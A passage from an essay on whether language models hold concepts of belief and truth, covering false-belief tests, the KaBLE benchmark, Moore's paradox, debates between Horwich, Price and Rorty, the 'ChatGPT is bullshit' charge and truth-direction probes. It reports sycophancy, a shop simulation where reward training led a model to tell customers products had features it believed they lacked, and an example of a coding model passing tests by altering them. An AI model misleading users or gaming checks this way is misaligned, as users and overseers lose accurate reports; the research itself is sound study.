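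Perfect scores on such a famous test prove little by themselves, because the training text is full of discussions of it. Researchers can check the training data for copies of the test stories. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) searched the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 for the stories by Trott and colleagues and found none, so those models could not have memorised the answers. Researchers can also alter a story so that the familiar answer is wrong. De Haan and colleagues wrote new stories on principles that had led GPT-3 to fail. In one, Jake fills a shoe box with toys and writes "nike shoes" on the lid himself. With its reasoning switched off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then changed its answer when asked why. With reasoning on, it answered altered versions of this kind correctly, as did the other reasoning models for the most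 part.

Nearly all the models still failed on two kinds of altered story. In an example of one kind, Adu puts a flower *on* a chest and leaves for school. Lin moves it to a suitcase, and Adu comes home. Anyone who pictures the room will probably expect Adu to see that the flower is gone. In its reasoning summary, Claude called the story "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. No model scored any points on this kind of story.

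The models seem to have applied a memorised pattern in the wrong place. De Haan and colleagues think instead that the models cannot visualise the scene. Both explanations may be true. Either way, the models missed what Adu could see, and their answer would have been right if he couldn't see it. Such a failure is poor evidence that they have no concept of a false belief, though it does show that their successes depend partly on recognising familiar stories.

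### Where the ability comes from

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) found that base models did worse than assistant models at these tasks, which would not be expected if premise 1 were the whole truth about models. In the test stories, one character has a false belief about a colour and another knows the truth. The model must say what the second character thinks the first believes. Both colours appear in the text, in random order, so a model cannot succeed by copying or by picking the last colour mentioned. Base models of up to 32 billion parameters failed, giving the true colour. Assistant models with about 7 billion parameters or more passed, and the most advanced made no errors.

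Further training therefore matters, but part of the ability may develop before it. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for studying how networks work, reports that models develop separate attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) for judging facts and for attributing beliefs to others. When the heads for judging facts fail, another person's belief distorts the model's answer about the facts. If the heads for attributing beliefs fail, the model's own information overrides the other person's belief, much as it did for the three-year-olds who were asked about Maxi. Both kinds of head emerged gradually during pre-training. Perhaps pre-training forms these heads and later training gets the model to use them when someone asks a question, but the two papers used different tests, so this is only a guess.

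### Acting on what others believe

Daniel Dennett, whom Butterfill contrasts with Davidson, held that being aware of beliefs means being sensitive to them in practice, which a person could show by deliberately deceiving someone. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) gives models a task of this kind. The player can move people and objects between rooms and must give a character a false belief. To make Olivia wrong about where a laptop is, for example, the player takes her and the laptop to the break room, sends her to the cafeteria, and then moves the laptop to reception.

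A model's success at this task would be harder to dismiss as recall than a correct Sally-Anne answer, because the player has to work backwards from a belief to the events that would produce it. Success would be fairly convincing evidence that the model meets the Variation Requirement, but not the Truth Requirement, because a skilled mindreader could plan the same moves without meeting the latter.

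*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (2026) also requires models to act on what players know and believe, and reports specific weaknesses in how they model their own mental states. Some models could answer questions about a scene but could not use the answers. For the seven weakest models in one comparison, the researchers spelled out what each player knew. All seven almost always answered a check question about the facts correctly, but six did not consistently improve.

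The question about the tube is hard to put to a model fairly because the model, unlike the three-year-old, has a transcript of its earlier answer. If it said "sweets" before learning about the pencils, it can copy that answer without representing that it ever held anything false.

### Belief, knowledge and fact

In false-belief tasks the story supplies the facts, but in conversation a model often has its own information about whether a claim is true, and this may interfere with recognising that somebody believes it. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark, KaBLE, to examine this. It has 13,000 questions based on 1,000 statements, half true and half false. In one task the user writes "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?", and the answer is yes whether or not X is true. Another task asks the same question about a third person, such as Mary.

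Suzgun and colleagues found that 15 models confirmed that a third person held a false belief 80.7 per cent of the time, but confirmed that the user held one only 54.4 per cent of the time. GPT-4o confirmed that users held a belief 98.2 per cent of the time when the belief was true and 64.4 per cent when it was false.

The journal version of the study, published in November 2025, covered 24 models. According to IEEE Spectrum's *AI’s Wrong Answers Are Bad. Its Wrong Reasoning Is Worse*, newer models scored 95 per cent when a false belief was attributed to a third person, up from 79 per cent for older models, but only 62 per cent when the user stated the belief in the first person, up from 52 per cent. The newer models are GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later ones. According to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge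 and fact* (2025), the models tended to correct the user's facts instead of acknowledging the belief.

In August 2026, Quang Minh Nguyen and Luis Frentzen Salim published *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, which retested the first-person task on ten open-weight assistant models. The table gives the percentage of users' beliefs that each model confirmed when the user wrote "I believe". For the last column, the researchers reminded the models to answer the question about the user's belief rather than check facts.

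| Model | True beliefs | False beliefs | False beliefs, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 | 25 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 51 | 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96 | 79 | 97 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99 | 91 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 85 | 28 | 90 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92 | 35 | 87 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 85 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94 | 33 | 96 |

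On average the models confirmed 62 per cent of false beliefs without the reminder and 93 per cent with it. Newer models did not always do better, since three of the four Qwen models, the newest in the table, were among the worst. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude, which may behave differently.

### A missing concept or a habit of correcting

Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025) says the original findings reveal fundamental gaps in how models understand human perspective. A model that denies the user's false belief superficially resembles a three-year-old who says that Maxi will go to the green cupboard, because both answer from the facts. But a model with no idea that beliefs can be false should also fail with Mary, and newer models hardly ever do. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain attributed the denials to a default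 tendency to check facts, which takes priority over recognising what the user believes.

The retest supports that diagnosis. Nguyen and Salim had another model classify a sample of the written reasoning. About 43 per cent of the responses included a check of whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, those responses were right 25 per cent of the time, and the rest were right 76 per cent of the time. In a typical case, a user "supposes" that Pope Urban III called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B misread the question as being about whether this was true, and correctly answered no to that question, pointing out that the pope and the religion were both wrong.

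Telling the models to check facts lowered their accuracy on false beliefs for every type of verb, and telling them not to check raised it. This is better evidence that checking facts causes the errors than the correlation alone, since some prompts might encourage both fact-checking and errors. The five largest models usually accepted that a user was "80% confident" of something false, but did much worse when the user was "100% confident". If the models lacked the concept of a false belief, their accuracy would not depend on the stated percentage. Perhaps a user who sounds certain seems more in need of correction.

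Nguyen and Salim also reduced the models' attention to the claim during answer generation. In Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the confirmation of false beliefs from 59 to 71 per cent and barely affected the model's ability to judge whether the same claims were true. It made little or no difference in most of the other models, so the mechanism is still unclear.

Training could plausibly have instilled the habit. Developers reward assistant models for accurate answers, and users who state falsehoods often benefit from a correction, whereas Mary isn't there to receive one. These results can't confirm that explanation, because they come only from assistant models. People also seldom say something and then ask someone else, "Do I believe that X?", so a model might reasonably take the question as a clumsy way of asking whether X is true.

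The benchmark is therefore weak evidence for premise 2. A high score would also be weak evidence against it, because the right answer is always yes, and a program could get every item right by looking for the words of the statement in the question, without understanding anything.

### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in the 1940s that some sentences can be true even though nobody can sensibly assert them. One example is "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," which is true whenever it rains without the speaker believing it. Robin can sensibly say the same of Tom, or of herself yesterday, but not of herself now, because asserting that it is raining presents her as believing it. Someone who sees what is wrong with the sentence seems to understand that belief and fact can differ, and that a speaker cannot sensibly point to such a difference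 in her own current beliefs.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 200 sentences of this kind on 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5. Overall, the models accepted them less often than ordinary sentences and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences didn't make the models accept them more often. In another version, Robin reads "The side gate is closed" aloud from a worksheet in class and adds that she doesn't believe it. Reading aloud doesn't commit her to anything, and the models accepted the sentence more often, by 53 percentage points when they wrote out their reasoning and by 40 when they didn't. The classroom setting made much less difference to ordinary sentences.

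So the models were not reacting to a string of words. But the researchers also asked them what Robin could say in various situations and, separately, which situations she might be in if she said a given sentence. Suppose her evidence shows that the gate is closed and she believes that it isn't. The models answered that she could say only that the gate isn't closed. But when given the sentence "it is closed, but I don't believe that", they included this situation among those she might be in. Such mismatches became more frequent when the models reasoned in writing, and more than 89 per cent of the written reasoning from the Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

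That conclusion may be too strong, although it fits a defender's picture of a system that knows a lot about belief without applying that knowledge to anyone. A model that recalls a rule and then correctly exempts Robin when she reads from a worksheet is making some use of the idea of what a speaker vouches for. It would also help to know how consistent people are across both sets of questions, since many might struggle to say what Robin could assert about the gate.

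## What having the concept of truth amounts to

If a model rejects "It is closed, but I don't believe that" but gives inconsistent answers about what Robin can say, it has learned at least part of how people talk about belief and fact. Whether it also has the concept of truth depends on how much that concept includes. Some philosophers think having the concept takes little more than following one rule for the word "true". Others think a creature must also treat false claims as faults, or even care how things are.

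### The thin concept

Paul Horwich, a British philosopher, defends the best-known undemanding account. He thinks truth has no hidden nature for philosophers to discover. Someone has the concept if they are disposed to accept ordinary instances of this rule:

"p" is true if and only if p.

On some accounts, a person who has the concept of truth and accepts that snow is white will also accept that "snow is white" is true, and vice versa, without more evidence about snow. Horwich states this rule for propositions, but the version for sentences is easier to test. Philosophers call such accounts deflationary because they leave less to explain about truth than there seemed to be.

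Even if "it is true that snow is white" adds little to "snow is white", the word "true" is useful, according to Horwich, because it lets people generalise. A juror who trusts a witness but has forgotten half the testimony can still say "everything the witness said was true". Without the word, she would need a list too long for anyone to finish, saying that if the witness said the car was red, it was red, that if the witness said it was raining, it was raining, and so on for every claim the witness could have made.

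The rule has exceptions. If it applied to "This sentence is false", that sentence would be true if and only if it was false. Deflationists exclude such cases, and a model shouldn't have to solve a paradox that has troubled logicians since antiquity in order to have the concept of truth.

To test a model for the thin concept, one could take a claim new to it, such as "The Tarnside ferry runs on Tuesdays", and ask in separate conversations whether the ferry runs on Tuesdays and whether the sentence is true. The model should give "yes" about the same probability each time. If it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 for the first question and 0.3 for the second, it isn't following the rule, even if it can explain Horwich's book well.

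The tester should also apply "true" to claims the model can't see. Suppose the model learns that whatever Ann wrote on a card is true, and later that the card reads "The key is under the mat". It should conclude that the key is there. If it learns only what the card reads and that nothing is under the mat, it should conclude that what Ann wrote is false. If one of a witness's four statements turns out to be false, the model should stop accepting that everything the witness said was true, without rejecting the other three statements.

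Finally, the test should separate truth from things that usually accompany it. In a story, for example, all the villagers might think a bridge is safe, and an engineer might have certified it, even though its supports have rusted through. The sentence "The bridge is safe" is then false, but a system that had learned to use "true" for whatever people widely accept would wrongly call it true.

No published experiment seems to test this whole pattern. In many benchmarks, models label statements true or false, but a model could label "Canberra is the capital of Australia" correctly just because the sentence is familiar. Capable assistant models would probably pass most of the tests above, since each needs only a step or two of reasoning.

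Repeating textbook examples fluently would not be enough to show that a model has the concept of truth. Using "true" correctly with new sentences is better evidence, and Horwich, who thinks words get their meanings from how people use them, would not look for further understanding behind the use. But his account is about *accepting* sentences, not just producing them. Someone who thinks that models never accept anything, and only follow the text as the hiker followed her guide, can deny them even the thin concept. The experiments with planted facts bear more on that dispute than any test of the word "true" does.

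### Winning and truth

The philosopher Michael Dummett objected in 1959 that rules of this kind leave out the point of the concept. Someone could learn exactly which chess positions count as wins and still not understand what winning is, because they don't know that players try to win. Similarly, someone might apply the rule for "true" without knowing that people who make assertions should be trying to say what is true.

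Horwich can reply that the aim is real but isn't part of the concept. People should believe that snow is white only if snow is white, and that the shop is open only if the shop is open. These requirements are about snow and shops, and the word "true" just lets us state them all at once, by saying that people should believe only what is true. On this view, a model could have the concept of truth without having the aim.

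### Price's three norms

Huw Price, an Australian philosopher, argues that the aim does work that no grammatical device can do. Price (2026) recalls presenting the original version of his paper "Truth as Convenient Friction" in 1999, at a workshop with the American philosopher Richard Rorty, who became his main opponent on this question. Price distinguishes three norms, or standards, that people apply to assertions:

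- Sincerity: it is incorrect to assert that p without believing that p.
- Personal justification: it is incorrect to assert that p without having adequate grounds for believing it.
- Truth: it is incorrect to assert that p if it is not the case that p.

Suppose Maria tells a friend that the museum is open on Mondays. She read this on the museum's website that morning and believes it. But the website is out of date, and they arrive to find the doors locked. Maria was sincere and had good grounds, yet she was wrong, and she would admit it. Someone who understands this has the normative concept of truth, by which a claim is incorrect if it is false, however sincere and well supported it is.

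To show what the third norm adds, Price imagines a community without it, the Mo'ans, who make only "merely opinionated assertions". Lightbody's *Letting the Truth Out* describes them as criticising one another only for being insincere or lacking personal justification. When two of them agree, it is like calling out "ditto" in a bar. When one asserts that a bridge is safe and another that it isn't, and both are sincere and have their own grounds, neither sees any fault in the other, just as most people see none in someone who disagrees with them about whether soup needs salt.

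Price thinks that people without the norm of truth would have no reason to argue, and "the wheels of argumentation would not engage". We do have the norm, so a person who hears a contrary claim assumes that somebody has made a mistake, even if nobody has been dishonest or careless. That gives both speakers a reason to produce their evidence and perhaps change their minds. This is the friction in Price's title, "Truth as Convenient Friction". It is convenient because people who try to resolve their disagreements can pool what they know.

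The Mo'ans also show why Price thinks the thin concept is not enough. They could have a word that obeys Horwich's rule and use it to endorse everything a witness said. The word would have the same grammatical function as our "true", but their disagreements would still not matter to them.

Lightbody accepts that argument needs a third norm, but he thinks the norm is truthfulness and that Price has confused it with truth, the goal of inquiry. He appeals to a study by Olivier Mascaro and Olivier Morin, who suggest that children as young as two can sometimes recognise a false assertion. Lightbody acknowledges that the study had only about 50 children. If Mascaro and Morin are right, children may have the idea that a claim can be incorrect long before they can explain what a mistaken person will do.

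### Rorty's objection

Rorty thought sincerity and justification were the only norms that assertion needs. He took from earlier pragmatists the principle that "if something makes no difference to practice, it should make no difference to philosophy". When Maria is deciding whether to believe the museum is open, she can only look at the evidence. She can't check whether the belief is true separately from checking whether it is justified. So in practice, trying to believe what is true is no different from trying to believe what is justified.

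This does not mean Rorty defined truth as justification, though Lightbody's account of him sometimes comes close to saying he did. According to Knowles (2026), Rorty thought any attempt to reduce truth to justification or usefulness was futile, but denied that truth was a norm or goal of inquiry. He also gave "true" a cautionary use. Saying that a claim is justified but may not be true warns people that a better audience might later find it unjustified. In the museum example, the friend who has tried the door is such an audience.

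Price can accept Rorty's principle and reply that truth does make a difference to practice. The Mo'ans could notice that Maria's claim is justified to her and not to her friend, and leave it there. The rest of us don't, and something must explain why. Rorty could answer that people want to justify their beliefs to as many others as they can, and that this habit keeps conversation going without a further norm. He also resisted such a norm on political grounds, because he distrusted appeals to an authority outside human discussion.

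Price's side of the dispute better explains why people think a claim can be wrong even if every audience there will ever be finds it justified. A claim about how many birds landed on a roof one day in 1300 could be wrong in this way. A habit of persuading others doesn't explain why people think this. Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, tied truth to the opinion that inquirers would reach if they continued long enough. Price argued that this could not supply the norm, but Atkin replies in *Intellectual hope as convenient friction* that it can if Peirce's idea is understood as a hope that guides inquiry rather than as a definition of truth.

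Price and Rorty both expect someone who understands assertion to treat a conflict between two claims as a reason to look for better evidence. For testing a model, this agreement matters more than the difference between them.

### A model that agrees with everyone

Assistant models sometimes agree with whatever a user claims, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Suppose one user writes that a museum is open on Mondays, and the model agrees. In another conversation, a second user writes that the museum is closed on Mondays, and the model agrees again. The two answers conflict, but the conflict isn't visible within either conversation.

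This only partly resembles the Mo'ans' tolerance of disagreement. A Mo'an keeps their opinion when a neighbour disagrees, but the sycophantic model gives up its answer. It may therefore be breaking the first norm as well as the third, if it has an opinion at all. Giving way is also a response to disagreement, though a poor one, because it removes the conflict without finding out who is right.

In experiments by Suzgun and colleagues, models often corrected a user's false belief when asked only whether the user held it, which no Mo'an would do. The user was sincere and might have had good grounds, but the models still treated the claim as needing correction. A model may correct people without understanding why falsehood is a fault. Even so, the same family of systems can show too much of the third norm in one setting and too little in another, so it is hard to conclude from sycophancy alone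 that they lack the concept of truth.

One way to test whether a model has the normative concept of truth would be to give it two of its own conflicting answers, with no hint about which the user prefers, and see whether it looks for evidence that would settle the matter. A model with the concept should also treat the answer it rejects as wrong when it was given, not just as out of date. This test would be more revealing than asking whether two sincere and well-informed people who contradict each other can both be right, since a correct answer to that question would show only that the model has learned how people talk about disagreement.

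### Knowing what truth is and ignoring it

A person can say false things without concern and still have the concept of truth. In his essay *On Bullshit* (1986), the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt contrasted liars with people who talk without caring whether what they say is true. A liar has to consider what is true to lead others away from it. A student who bluffs through a seminar without having done the reading ignores what is true, though some of what the student says may be right by luck. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt says that the bullshitter might not mislead anyone about the facts or his own beliefs, but misrepresents "his enterprise" by appearing to try to get things right.

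To do that, the student must know what trying to get things right looks like. Frankfurt's bullshitter therefore has the concept of truth but ignores it. Anyone who calls a language model a bullshitter in this full sense must reject premise 2 of the popular argument, which says that models lack the concept.

Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, avoid this problem by distinguishing two kinds of bullshit. In a 2024 paper, they argue that ChatGPT's output is bullshit, which they define as any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to its truth. Bullshit is "hard" if the speaker intends to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to, and "soft" otherwise. In his talk *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, Humphries says Frankfurt seems sometimes to favour the hard kind and sometimes the soft.

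"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions, and so produces at least soft bullshit. If it has no intentions, it cannot intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its developers designed it to produce convincing text. True sentences may be more convincing than false ones, so ChatGPT may be right more often than chance, but so may a good human bluffer.

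Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT, like a rock, doesn't intend to convey truths. They say it differs from a rock because it produces text that looks like assertion, and because people built it to produce text that convinces readers.

They are more cautious in charging ChatGPT with hard bullshit. They argue that training resembles artificial selection and may give ChatGPT a function that amounts to an intention to pass for a speaker with beliefs and aims of its own. They also think people will predict its errors better by treating it as something that makes up whatever sounds right than as something that sees things that aren't there. That is why they object to the word "hallucination", which suggests that something unusual has gone wrong. The same process produces ChatGPT's true sentences and its false ones, and they consider both bullshit.

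### Replies to the charge

One difficulty is that being indifferent may itself require a mind, since we don't usually describe mindless things such as the wind as indifferent. A philosopher replying in the same journal proposed a definition that doesn't require mental states: a model bullshits when it responds to a factual question with a claim that nothing has assessed for truth or falsity. On this definition, a model can stop bullshitting by comparing a draft answer with reference texts, retrieving a passage and reporting it, or passing a calculation to a mathematics program. Its answer need not be true, nor its sources good, since a person who repeats what a bad newspaper says isn't bullshitting.

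In the philosopher's example, when asked in October 2023 about the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond, ChatGPT told a detailed story of a garden party in 1992. When asked the same question in November, it said there was no record of any such event. The second answer may have come from a checking procedure, or further training may have changed how the model responds to questions with false assumptions. Whether the model meets the definition depends on which explanation is right, unless something inside the model can count as assessing the claim.

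If changing the contents of a database that a model searches reliably changes its answer to match, the model is conveying the information in the only sense most users care about, whatever its developers first trained it to do. Hicks, Humphries and Slater doubted that search tools would make much difference, because they thought a model would use what it retrieved to make its text more convincing, not to convey the information. Their reasoning seems too quick, because it infers what a model is sensitive to from what the model is for. The argument from the training objective relies on the same weak inference.

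Others reject the framework altogether. Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* argues that the Glasgow paper misunderstands both the technology and Frankfurt, whose project was moral. On that reading, bullshitting reflects a fault of character, which something without a character cannot have. Wyatt's *Output first* proposes judging models by the quality of their output and leaving aside whether they are indifferent to anything. That is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot, but it does not address whether the chatbot has the concept of truth.

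The soft charge doesn't help premise 2 much either. It applies to anything that produces assertion-like text without intending to convey truths, so it would apply equally to a model that tracked the truth closely and one that didn't track it at all. We can tell these models apart only by comparing what each asserts with the information it has.

### Comparing belief with claim

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, devised a way to do this. For each of a set of statements, they take two measurements. The model's "internal belief", p, is the probability it gives to the statement when asked about it in a multiple-choice question. Its explicit claim, y, is 1 if it tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells the user that it is false. They then calculate how closely the claims follow the beliefs:

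bullshit index = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ σ) × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief in statements the model claims are true, μ₀ is the average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the proportion of statements it claims are true. The quantity r is a correlation, so it lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it claims that only the first and last are true, the average belief is 0.5 in both groups, so r is zero and the index is 1. If it claims that only the last two are true, r is −0.99 and the index is again 0.01. The index is the same as in the first case because a consistent liar's claims depend on its beliefs as closely as an honest speaker's do, but the sign of r distinguishes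 the two.

The index doesn't measure whether a model's beliefs are accurate. A model that repeats a misconception it believes scores near 0, and Liang and colleagues describe such an answer as an honest mistake. On this measure, honest mistakes are the ordinary result of a model having a wrong belief and making a claim that matches it, whereas according to the popular argument, models can't make honest mistakes.

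Liang and colleagues used the index to study the effect of training that rewards a model for satisfying users. They simulated a shop in which a customer can see only the prices and asks an assistant model for a product with a particular feature. In some cases they told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, in others that it lacked the feature, and in the rest they told it nothing either way. Another model then judged what the assistant's reply had claimed. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b, a small model from Meta, told the customer that the cheapest product had the feature.

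| What the assistant knew | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5 | 97.8 |
| Nothing either way | 20.9 | 84.5 |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8 | 67.9 |

Before the training, the model's claims depended fairly strongly on what it knew, with an association of 0.575 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Afterwards the association was 0.269. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training made the model more indifferent to the truth, rather than confused about it. Its internal beliefs deteriorated less than its reports of them, and it often claimed that a product had a feature even when it gave this a low probability.

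This pattern is closer to Frankfurt's student than to a system that cannot tell true from false. But the index can be high even when claims depend on beliefs. If a speaker's degrees of belief in 100 statements are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the speaker denies only the least likely statement, the index is about 0.83, even though every claim follows from the beliefs by a fixed rule. The trained model may similarly have learned to say yes on very slight grounds. A salesperson who did that would deserve the criticism, but "indifferent" might not be the right word for someone who still refuses to assert the most unlikely things.

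The "internal belief" is also another output, given in answer to a different question. The result shows that the model kept information about the product and did not pass it on. A shop's database could do the same if someone programmed it to display "yes" beside every entry, and nobody would credit the database with a concept of truth. Liang and colleagues also tested only small models for this part of their work, and rewarded them for immediate satisfaction, so the figures are weak evidence about assistants whose developers reward accuracy.

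### Answering to the world

The American philosopher John Haugeland complained in 1979 that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He later developed this into the view that a thought can be about an object only if the thinker has some idea of the range of what is possible for the object and refuses to accept results outside that range.

Haugeland argues that people hold their claims to the world, and not just to the rules of their practice, by being willing to question any part of that practice, including their own beliefs. Suppose a nurse's thermometer shows 52°C, a temperature nobody survives, for a patient who is sitting up and chatting. If she simply wrote it down, she would be sincere and would have followed the procedure, but she would not be holding her record to the patient's actual condition. A good nurse takes the temperature again. If she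 gets the same result, she tries another thermometer, and if every thermometer in the ward gave the same reading, she would eventually have to question what she had learned about the human body.

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist influenced by Haugeland, applied the idea to machine learning in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He distinguishes reckoning, the skilled calculation that computers do, from judgement. On his account, a system that judges a patient's condition, for example, must distinguish the patient from its representation of the patient, and go by the patient's actual condition when the two conflict. Smith thinks this requires commitment, meaning that getting things right must matter to the system. He did not think the systems of the time were close to being capable of judgement.

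A language model connected to tools can meet some of these conditions in a limited way. Suppose a model monitoring a hospital's records receives the 52°C reading. Flagging the number as impossible would be a start. It would be better if the model also requested a second reading without being told to, considered whether the thermometer, the data feed or its own assumptions were at fault, and corrected any earlier advice that had relied on the reading. Cases where the model could take an easier course would be the most informative. For example, a model writing software may be able to make a failing program pass its tests by changing the tests. If it repairs the program even when nobody would notice the difference, its behaviour depends on whether the program works, and not just on whether the tests pass.

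Haugeland and Smith could say that even this is not enough, because nothing is at stake for the model. But that requirement seems too strong as an account of having the concept of truth. A doctor who checks readings carefully only to keep her job still judges whether her patient has a fever. Frankfurt's student has the concept even though he has no commitment to the truth of what he says in the seminar.

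Haugeland's best reply is that the student's indifference to truth is confined to the seminar. The student bluffs about the reading, but he checks the time of his train and would be annoyed to find he had got it wrong. If someone treated every question the way the student treats the seminar, it would be hard to see how they could know what truth is. A single kind of behaviour in a language model, such as flattering customers in a simulated shop, is therefore weak evidence either way. There would be stronger evidence that the model lacks the concept of truth if, on every subject, it failed to follow the facts whenever something else, such as the user's approval, favoured a different answer.

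## Whether models represent truth internally

The "beliefs" that Liang and colleagues measured in the simulated shop were model outputs. Hidden states could provide more independent evidence, because a network might encode that a statement is false while computing an answer that asserts it. Shanahan argued that nothing inside a model can be sensitive to the truth of the sentences it predicts. Researchers have used probes to look for such sensitivity since about 2022. They regularly find that true and false statements produce different hidden states, but it is much less clear whether the difference amounts to a representation of truth.

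### Finding a truth direction

Researchers train probes on statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Chile", usually using the hidden state at the full stop, where the network can combine information from the whole sentence. The simplest kind of probe is the average hidden state for the true statements minus the average for the false ones. Researchers call this difference a truth direction.

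Suppose a hidden state contained two numbers instead of several thousand. If true statements average (2, 1) and false ones average (0, 1), the direction from false to true is (2, 0), which points along the first axis. The midpoint of the averages is (1, 1), so the probe classifies a statement as true when its first number is above 1. It classifies a new statement at (1.7, 0.4) as true and one at (0.3, 1.5) as false.

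Now suppose "Paris is not in France" has the hidden state (1.8, 3) and "Paris is not in Chile" has (0.2, 3). The probe classifies the first as true and the second as false, and it is wrong both times. In this example, the first number records whether the city and the country belong together, and the second records whether the sentence contains "not". A sentence without "not" is true exactly when the city and country belong together, so the original statements could not reveal the problem. With the new sentences included, no straight line across the plot separates the true sentences from the false ones. To separate them, the hidden state would need a third number that is high for true statements with or without "not".

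Early probes failed in a similar way. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for directions in a model's internal activations that track truth. They didn't label any statements as true or false, relying instead on the fact that a statement and its negation should have opposite truth values. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a separate neural network on labelled statements, and it classified common facts with over 80 per cent accuracy. But those statements included no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein recount in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) that accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when they added some. Training the probes on other negated sentences didn't fix the problem, and Burns's method also proved fragile.

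Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found directions in models' activations that separate true statements from false ones across topics and sentence structures. In 2024 Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler proposed that models represent truth in two dimensions. One dimension puts true statements on the same side whether or not they contain "not", while the other switches the sides of true and false statements when they are negated.

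Probes for truth have had difficulty with new datasets as well as with negation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, trained a probe on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B using TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. It classified 82 per cent of answers correctly on new questions from the same test, but averaged only 54 per cent on eight other datasets, where guessing would give 50. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63 per cent. After training on more than 40 datasets, a probe reached about 70 per cent on kinds of task it had not been trained on. An average of ten examples per dataset was enough for good performance, so the variety of examples evidently mattered more than the number. A likely explanation is that the hidden states contain a signal common to many subjects, but a probe trained on one dataset relies on whatever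 most easily separates true from false in that dataset.

### Why predicting text might separate true from false

Training could lead a language model to separate true statements from false ones even if, as in premise 1 of the popular argument, the model learns only which text tends to follow which. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this could happen. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model can predict later statements better if it registers whether an earlier one was true.

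Inferring whether a text is reliable can improve a model's predictions. In a hypothetical collection of texts about cities, half always name the right country and half name one of 100 countries at random. A model that ignores the earlier text should give "Italy" a probability of 0.505 after "Rome is in". If the text began with "Paris is in France", it is almost certainly from the reliable half. A model that uses this information can raise the probability to 0.99, which reduces its loss from 0.68 to 0.01 when "Italy" comes next. If the text began with "Paris is in Chile", it must be from the unreliable half, and the probability of "Italy" should fall to 0.01.

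Ravfogel and colleagues trained a very simple one-layer network on data in which true statements occurred together, as did false ones. The network memorised individual facts within a few training steps. Over a much longer period, it developed hidden states that a straight line could divide into true and false, which improved its predictions. Experiments on full-sized pretrained models supported this pattern. Training on next-token prediction can therefore produce a truth direction without anyone rewarding the model for truthfulness.

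The mechanism is also a reason to be cautious about what the direction means. In this case, the model predicts better by identifying the kind of text it is processing, and truth matters only as a clue to that. If otherwise careful writers often repeat a misconception, training the model this way would do little to make it group that misconception with the falsehoods.

### Where the directions stop working

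Many of these studies report AUC rather than accuracy. AUC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. An AUC near 0 means that the probe separates the statements almost perfectly but gives the false ones higher scores.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four assistant models from the Llama and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the early layers of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" classified similar statements almost perfectly. On negated statements its AUC was about 0, meaning it scored nearly all false statements above true ones. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe classified both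 kinds well. Poulis and colleagues infer that early-layer probes mostly pick up surface features of a sentence, and that the two dimensions Bürger found reflect an intermediate stage in the network's computation of whether a sentence is true.

Some of the harder statements required counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Others were sums with one, two or three operations. The table gives results from layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B.

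| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sums with one operation | Plain, negated and paired statements about cities | 0.96 |
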